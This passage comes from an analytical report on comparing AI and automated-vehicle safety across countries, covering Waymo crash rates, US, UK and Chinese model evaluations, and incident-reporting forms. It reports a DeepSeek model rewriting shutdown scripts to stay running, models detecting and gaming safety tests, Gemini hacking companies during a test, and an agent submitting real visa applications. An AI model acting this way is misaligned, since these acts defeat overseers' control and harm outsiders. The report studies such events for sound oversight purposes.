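| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
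| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The injury result doesn't depend much on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74%. The serious injury result is less robust because it is based on about three crashes. Waymo classifies these from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even two more serious crashes, though, would only lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%.

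A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, broke the results down by crash type. Waymo's summary reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87 to 99%). In the latest data, the reduction is smallest for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48%. This fits the idea that careful driving can prevent many collisions but can't stop other drivers from running into the car.

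Researchers have also published the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which gives guidance on how to do such studies. One of its aims is to match the automated and human data as closely as the available records allow. Waymo says its research follows the checklist and points to an assessment in the appendix of its own paper. Scanlon was the first author of both the checklist and the paper behind Waymo's human benchmarks. Compliance with the checklist is therefore not an independent check on Waymo, though the checklist itself may be sound.

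Waymo also has an interest in the result. It supplies the crash reports and the mileage, chose the outcomes to highlight, and built the model that adjusts the human rate. It publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it used, so outsiders can check how it classified them, but the mileage is harder to check. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

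The IIHS study is the best independent check so far. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the second figure is very close to Waymo's own 82%. The insurers who fund IIHS have no obvious reason to favor Waymo. But the study used the crash reports that Waymo files with NHTSA, so any crash Waymo failed to report would be missing from both studies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also says that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

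Results for individual cities show how much crash comparisons depend on local records. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

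Waymo's injury data support this explanation, showing a 90% reduction in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The two studies cover different periods, but San Francisco is unlikely to be both Waymo's best city for avoiding injuries and one of its worst for avoiding minor crashes. If police there record few minor crashes by human drivers, the recorded human rate is too low and Waymo's advantage looks too small. Police recording could easily differ more between two countries than between two American cities.

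### How many miles before deaths can be compared

Deaths are hard to hide, but they are so rare that even Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a good comparison with another fleet.

If a fleet has driven *M* miles without a fatal crash, the upper 95% limit on its fatal crash rate is about 3 ÷ *M*. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is safer. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, even if the other driver was to blame.

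Comparing two fleets that are both safer than humans takes much longer. A standard approximation for the distance that each fleet needs is:

miles per fleet = 7.85 × (1/*a* + 1/*b*) ÷ (ln(*b*/*a*))²

Here *a* and *b* are the two fleets' true crash rates per mile, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to the fleets in the invented example, whose true ratios are 0.25 and 0.45, and assumes the same human crash rate in both countries. The human rates for injuries are Waymo's benchmarks.

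| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Miles that each fleet needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | About 37 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | About 670 million |
| Death | 0.01 | About 14 billion |

Fourteen billion miles is about 52 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would take around 70 years to drive 14 billion. Larger fleets will shorten that time, but the software would change many times before they had driven that far, so the result would describe versions no longer in use.

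For now, injury crashes are the most practical basis for an international comparison. Airbag deployments would be a useful second measure because counting them doesn't require deciding what qualifies as an injury, such as whether to include a sore neck.

### The freeway ban

An average crash rate can also miss a serious hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

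The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into construction zones with workers in them. Waymo cars had done the same thing on May 18, and earlier restrictions and corrective measures hadn't solved the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective action.

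Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The incident would therefore not have counted toward Waymo's crash rate. The federal order covers only crashes, so it wouldn't have required a report either. NHTSA had declined in May to require reports of near misses, saying they would increase the burden on companies.

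Even if such incidents caused crashes, the average crash rate might barely change. Suppose a fleet drives one mile in every 10,000 through construction zones, and its injury crash rate there is 100 times its usual 0.67 per million miles. Its overall rate would rise by about 1%, to 0.68. That change would be far too small to detect with Waymo's data, but the people working in those zones would face a very large risk.

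The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, had welcomed the IIHS study in July. He said regulators should judge these cars on consistent data over millions of miles, not on overreactions to "a single viral video". That is good advice for deciding whether a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, but bad advice for deciding whether to allow it on a particular kind of road, where a few similar failures can be enough to reveal a fault. The DMV could act on the fault without taking the whole fleet off the road because its April 2026 rules let it restrict the types of road a company may use. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

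The ban could even make Waymo's crash rate look worse. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so if Waymo's cars now drive a larger share of their miles on city streets, their overall rate may rise even though they no longer drive into freeway construction zones.

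## Giving systems from different countries the same test

An analyst who doubts the reports from two countries can test the systems directly. In a common test, one organisation gives systems from different countries the same tasks and records every failure itself. The number of tasks is the exposure, one definition of failure applies to every system, and no company decides what to report. If the scoring is accurate, the capture share is 100% for every system, so the ratio of their failure rates needs no correction for unreported events.

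A common test doesn't measure how much harm a system causes in use. If two chatbots each give dangerous medical advice in 2% of test conversations, the one that more people ask about their health will do more damage. Beijing's track tests had the same limit, because a track has no real traffic. Testers can also only examine systems they can access. A test of models on the market would have missed the unreleased OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

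### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that it used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable than the American models to hijacking, in which planted instructions divert an AI agent from its task, and to jailbreaking, in which a user's prompts get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

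CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 measured something else. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, all of which test what a model can do. None tests what it refuses to do. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Withheld from the public? | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 97% |
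| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | Yes | 78% | 44% |

CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty, so a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated both from the test results and put capability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are more than 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

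By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model matched American models that were two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the apparent gap between the two countries by about six months.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, each model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

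The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, if Kimi K3 and the model with six successes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

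These results make the American models look like the more dangerous hacking tools, but the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore get more help from the weaker model. Finding out would require running the same tasks with every model's safeguards on.

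### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that test AI. UK AISI (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

The network's second joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It aimed to build a better shared testing method, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the US. Three members, including the EU's AI Office,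 ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The exercises are useful because testers can get different scores from the same benchmark, though they were not designed to rank countries. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suggests this is probably due to differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of text the model may produce. If one institute tested the American models and another the Chinese ones, such differences could be mistaken for a difference between the countries.

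### What a Chinese tester found

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tests Chinese and American models side by side. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the first report from its monitoring platform, which covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. The platform scores each model's dangerous capabilities and its safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index for each of four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

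OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. They were also the only families that always scored above 80 out of 100 against a set of 31 jailbreaking methods. But the results did not divide neatly by country. The hacking, biology and chemistry risks of DeepSeek's models rose and then fell, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok, an American model, increased sharply.

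Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in August 2026 that the risk indices had risen severalfold. A second version of the platform had launched on July 19, so anyone comparing the new figures with those from 2025 should first check whether the method changed.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) is a more detailed study of one model, comparing the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the April version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The August version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas tested (the platform's four plus harmful manipulation). Its safety had improved substantially since April, so the spring results may no longer describe the model people use under the same name.

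The model was still vulnerable to attack. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In 40% of the relevant cases, the model also rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running. With additional filters and controls outside the model, that figure fell to 12%.

Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a similar programme. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* tests models from Alibaba and ByteDance alongside ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

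### Choices that change the result

The choice of risks to test can determine which country looks safer. Chinese authorities are building a national safety benchmark, and *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among their concerns. A model could do well on data leaks and hallucinations but badly on jailbreaking. There is no neutral way to combine these results, so anyone who claims that one country's models are safer should name the risk.

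Test results can also depend on the language of the prompts. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested the model only in English would learn little about how it censors answers in Chinese. Safeguards against self-harm or fraud could also vary by language if developers train them mostly in one.

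A tester must also decide whether to download a model's weights or use the developer's hosted service. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented hardware and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. This method shows how the model behaves for anyone who downloads it, but leaves out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Suppose a closed American model rewrote its shutdown script in 20% of cases when tested through its public service, while DeepSeek's model did so in 40% of cases without filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek's model would look twice as bad as the American one if tested without filters, but better if tested with them.

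It is legitimate to compare systems either with or without their guardrails. A government worried about criminals should use the result without guardrails, because criminals can download the weights and run the model without them. A school that buys access to the hosted service needs the result with guardrails.

Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost none of this ability a few months earlier and now come close to American ones.

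Differences in how often models notice they are being tested can bias a comparison even when every model gets identical prompts. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of cases when they don't notice the test and 5% when they do. Model A notices 60% of the tests and model B only 10%. A's measured failure rate is then 11% and B's is 18.5%, so B looks about 1.7 times as dangerous as A even though they are equally safe. If American models were better at spotting tests in 2025, comparisons from that year may have overstated their relative safety.

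Concordia AI saw frequent signs of such awareness in its shutdown tests and advises caution in interpreting them. The 40% could therefore be too low, or too high if a model that recognises a fictional scenario treats it as a game.

### When the tester has an interest in the result

CAISI, which evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, is part of a government that wants American companies to win. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluation was part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed low adoption alongside poor security among DeepSeek's failings, though how many people use a model has no bearing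 on whether it is safe.

The usual reply, that others can rerun the tests, is only partly true. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so sceptics can download the model and run the public benchmarks on it. The American half of the comparison is harder to rerun because few outsiders can get GPT-5.5 or its rivals with the safeguards switched off, as CAISI and UK AISI did for the hacking tests. Outsiders also can't run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. The two withheld benchmarks in the table showed much larger gaps than the two public ones, so the results least favourable to DeepSeek are also among the hardest to check.

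A rerun also can't correct a biased choice of questions. It could confirm that DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models, but measuring how often American models repeat their own government's claims would require a different test. CAISI committed to its 2026 benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones that DeepSeek did well on, but it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were likely to lead.

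There is still good reason to take CAISI's findings seriously. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, an awkward result for American companies. Testers with different interests have also found similar weaknesses. Concordia AI, which is Chinese, reported weak protection against jailbreaks in a study that DeepSeek paid for, although the fee did not depend on the outcome and DeepSeek had no right to change the findings. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

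This agreement is evidence that DeepSeek's models resist attack poorly without extra guardrails, but it doesn't show that Chinese models in general are less safe. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is possible, since a hidden behaviour might appear only after a rare trigger, but it is equally true of models from any country. Anyone who applies the warning only to Chinese models could use it to dismiss every reassuring result about them.

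### Grades for company policies

Some widely quoted comparisons grade companies, largely on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and 37 indicators, including safety plans, protection for whistleblowers and outside testing. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew. Here are the grades for five of the nine:

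| | Anthropic (US) | Meta (US) | Z.ai (China) | Alibaba Cloud (China) | DeepSeek (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D+ | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | D- |
| Answered the survey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Meta scored higher overall than two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lower than both on current harms. The current harms grade is the closest the index comes to measuring how the models behave. It includes scores from four sets of safety benchmarks, but it also covers privacy, military use and the handling of incidents, so it isn't a pure test result.

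The four developers that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral) took the last four places. They may be less careful, or just less willing to talk to an American non-profit. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. To make the grading fairer, it gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, which relies less than the American system on companies publishing their own policies.

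*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only developers' written plans for managing severe risks. A developer that manages those risks well but publishes no plan would get no credit for it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested other models privately, so the count doesn't measure how much testing they did. Without the same count for American releases, it also can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

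Disclosure is still useful because it lets outsiders check test results and criticise plans. A government judging whether it would hear about a dangerous failure also has good reason to look at a company's record of openness. But a plan is weak evidence of what a company will do. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, yet they hold its top four places.

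A company can also raise its grade without making its models safer. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before Concordia AI's study of DeepSeek came out. Independent testing is one of the indicators, so the study could improve DeepSeek's next grade even though it found that the model's safeguards often fail under attack.

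## Shared definitions and a common reporting form

Shared tests can't measure harm in everyday use. Countries can compare that harm only if they record incidents in the same way. The OECD has done the most to make this possible, publishing definitions in 2024 and a reporting form in February 2025. It intends both to complement national reporting rules rather than replace them.

### The OECD's definitions

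Perset and Aranda sort events by severity into hazards, serious hazards, incidents, serious incidents and disasters. An incident is serious if it causes a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

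Under the notes to the definitions, psychological harm counts as harm to health, and an organisation's financial losses count as harm to property. Disinformation and hate speech count as violations of rights. An incident can also happen before a model is released, for example if its developer infringes copyright by training it on someone else's data.

Each country decides which incidents and hazards to address and how bad an incident must be to count as serious. Countries also differ on what critical infrastructure includes. Suppose an AI-generated video misleads voters about where to vote. In a country that treats elections as critical infrastructure, an analyst might classify this as a disruption of infrastructure, which counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible. Elsewhere it would be a harm to communities, which must be serious but need not be irreversible. The same video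 could therefore cause a serious incident in one country and an ordinary incident in another.

Perset and Aranda aligned the OECD's definition of a serious incident with a draft of the EU AI Act, but it differs from the definition in the final Act. The Act counts any breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, while the OECD counts only serious breaches. The OECD also includes serious harm to communities, which the Act leaves out.

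### The form's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill gaps, and only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory.

| Group | Mandatory criteria | Optional criteria |
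|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People and planet (3) | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which of the OECD's AI principles are involved |
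| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information (3) | None | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

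A complete report therefore doesn't have to give the date, the country or the AI system. This makes sense for a form that anyone can submit, since a scam victim may not know which model produced the cloned voice. But a report that doesn't name the country can't be used to compare countries. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria mandatory, and any country that wants comparable figures should start with those three.

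### One incident on the form

Anthropic's accidental visa applications, which Hoefer describes, show what the form captures. A completed version might look like this, with the seven mandatory criteria first:

| Criterion | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | AI model submits real visa applications during a test |
| Description | A practice form failed to load. The model found the real form on a government website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. |
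| How the AI system is related | Direct cause; possibly also human error in setting up the test |
| Submitter | Employee of the developer |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's public disclosure |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | "Public interest/critical infrastructure", or "other" |
| Date of first known occurrence | May 2026 |
| Country | United States |
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Industry | Public administration |
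| Breadth of deployment | "Other": internal test |
| Level of autonomy | High: no human approved each action |

A developer in another country could learn from this report that an agent with web access may use a real website when a practice copy fails. The predefined answers would also make it easy to find similar cases, such as other hazards involving highly autonomous systems and government services.

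The form requires a type of harm even for a hazard, so the submitter has to choose which harm might have happened. Two careful people could choose differently, so these answers are less certain than they look. The form also has no field for the number of events, so the 20 applications appear only in the description.

Another weakness is that the form records only when the problem first occurred, although the model submitted applications in both May and August. It doesn't record when Anthropic discovered the problem, so nobody could use these reports to compare how quickly companies notice failures. The European Commission's template includes start, end and detection dates, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but doesn't define them precisely. For example, an incident could "end" when the company fixes the system or when the last victim recovers.

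The form also collects little information about why an AI agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the tools and information available, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. In the visa case, the failed practice form and the open web access were contextual factors. Mistaking the real website for a practice one would be a cognitive error, but determining whether the model did so would require the agent's activity log, including its written reasoning, which the OECD form does not collect.

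### Why the same form doesn't produce comparable rates

If every country adopted the form, their incident reports would be much easier to compare. Their incident rates would still not be comparable, because the form standardises how countries describe incidents but doesn't change most of the steps that turn an event into a statistic.

| Step or quantity | What the form standardises | What an analyst would also need |
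|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing | The date of discovery, and whether a monitor, an employee or an outsider noticed the event |
| Link to an AI system | Six kinds of link | How certain the link is, and on what evidence |
| Threshold | Names for the levels of severity | The rule that required the report, or a note that it was voluntary |
| Reporting | Information about the submitter | A regular statement from each company with a duty to report, even if it had no incidents |
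| Publication | Nothing | How many reports the authority received, published and withheld |
| Exposure | Four bands, from a pilot project to widespread deployment | Miles, tasks or hours of use in the same period |
| Counting | Nothing | The number of events in each report, and a shared reference number to reveal duplicates |

Every company has to report its exposure in a separate return, say once a quarter, because a company with no incidents never fills in the incident form. The form's bands for breadth of deployment also can't replace an exposure figure, since a system used across one country belongs in the "broad" band whether it handles a thousand tasks a day or a billion.

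Suppose Country A requires reports only of serious incidents and publishes 40, while Country B requires reports of all incidents and publishes 300. If both use the existing OECD form, an analyst can select the 50 reports from B marked as serious and compare 50 with 40 instead of 300 with 40. If quarterly returns also show 10 million tasks in A and 25 million in B, then A has four serious incidents per million tasks and B has two, so the ranking reverses.

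Even then, A may only be recording a larger share of its events. Information on how each event came to light would help to check this. In US aviation, several groups report aircraft collisions with wildlife. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources. An analyst could use such overlap to estimate how many events went unreported, but only if reports about the same event carry the same reference number.

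Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD form with two alternatives, the European Commission's template and a proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission asks for serial numbers and software versions, CSET for technical documents about the model, and the OECD for the context in which people used it. The Commission's template focuses on harm to users, while the OECD's also covers groups such as children and workers. If a self-driving car hit a cyclist, the OECD form would have an obvious place to record who was affected, but the Commission's might not.

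### Which events companies should have to report

The fields on a form matter less if countries disagree about when someone has to fill it in. They disagree about whether to include near misses and failures during testing, and whether to cover only the most advanced models.

The right definitions and reporting form depend on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes seven choices behind any reporting system, which are its purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. A system for learning needs candid reports and usually avoids punishment, while one for holding companies responsible has to identify them and may fine them. Few systems do both. Comparing countries instead requires each country to capture a similar share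 of the same events, even if those events are few.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is the way the failures of 2026 came to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI also recommends:

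- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- plans to fix each failure, with checks that the company carried them out and shared the lessons with other developers.

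One reason to count near misses is that they are more common than harm, and larger counts are less affected by chance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. If a country records 900 near misses in a year, the underlying average is probably between about 840 and 960. Relative to the count, that range is much narrower than it would be for a handful of deaths.

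The precision of near-miss counts is misleading if countries record different shares of their near misses. Staff who fear punishment can leave out a near miss much more easily than a death. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding faults, and for tracking one company whose practices stay the same, than for ranking countries.

The restriction to frontier models is harder to defend. Matias and Zhang argue in a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell that thresholds based on computing power can't account for AI agents. They would select systems by their autonomy, their tools and the setting in which people use them. These criteria would cover a small model that can make payments for a bank's customers, but might not cover a larger one that only summarises articles.

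Matias and Zhang also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open model often can't see what happens to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a European Commission poll in which people with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI users behave similarly, a reporting duty that applies only to model developers will miss many of the complaints that reach the businesses using their models.

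When an incident happens during testing, it may be unclear who should report it. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it. A law could require Google, the laboratory or both to report such an incident. If two countries chose differently, one could count the same event once and the other could count it twice. It makes little sense to leave out tests that affect outsiders, because the hacked companies suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on the market.

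### The costs of a wide scope

A wide duty to report takes time to comply with, and the regulator has to read the reports it receives. If near misses were 300 times as common as harm, a regulator that now receives 50 reports of harm a year could receive another 15,000 of near misses, or 60 every working day. Many might be ordinary product complaints. Software could help sort them, but the regulator might still overlook the few reports that mattered.

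Narrow rules also have drawbacks if companies can exploit the wording. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A clear definition may be more effective than a broad one, although a fall in complaints is only an indirect measure of safety.

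The most serious objection to a wide scope is that it can discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that must report every failure it finds could improve its record by running fewer tests or keeping fewer logs. Matias and Zhang say that New York's RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, gives models incentives to mislead testers and investigators. A low count of reported failures could therefore reflect weak testing or a deceptive model instead of a safe one.

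GovAI's safe harbour would remove some of the legal risk of reporting, but not the bad publicity. Confidential reporting has had mixed results in other industries. The US system for aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical information, so a voluntary scheme for them could easily have the same low participation as the railway's.

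These objections apply more strongly to a single broad reporting duty than to collecting near misses at all. In 2024 CSET proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and a channel for the public. For comparisons between countries, the mandatory part could be fairly narrow, covering deaths, serious injuries and agents that break into other people's systems, with published counts and exposure. Near misses and failures that stay inside the laboratory could go through a confidential channel and should be excluded from the published counts. Developers should also report how many tests they ran, so that those that test the most don't look the most dangerous.

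### Common rules for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone further than the OECD by also setting requirements for companies. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed them together, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports.

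The rules are set out in two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, identifies as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 international agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which leaves each country to put the rules into its own law. The EU, Britain and Japan also belong to the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The Straits Times reports that the rules take effect in January 2027, but American and Chinese companies won't have to follow the global regulation until their own governments adopt it.

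According to S&P Global, manufacturers must monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment, and the vehicles must carry data recorders. These duties are important because the rules contain few strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Reports on deployed vehicles can then show whether the system is as safe as the manufacturer claimed.

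The rules could solve part of the problem with California's and Beijing's figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document includes reporting templates and defines thresholds for "critical occurrences". If both places used those thresholds, an analyst could start with events defined the same way, which was never possible with disengagements.

The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group's list of issues for later includes thresholds, the practical side of in-service monitoring and the provisions on mutual recognition. It also reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments on monitoring and reporting, along with an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. China is writing mandatory national standards that add more detailed requirements. If those include extra reportable events, analysts should compare only the events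 on the shared list.

National authorities will presumably also decide what to publish. In May, NHTSA refused to collect mileage with its crash reports. If it keeps that position, American reports in the UN format still won't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Common reports for banks

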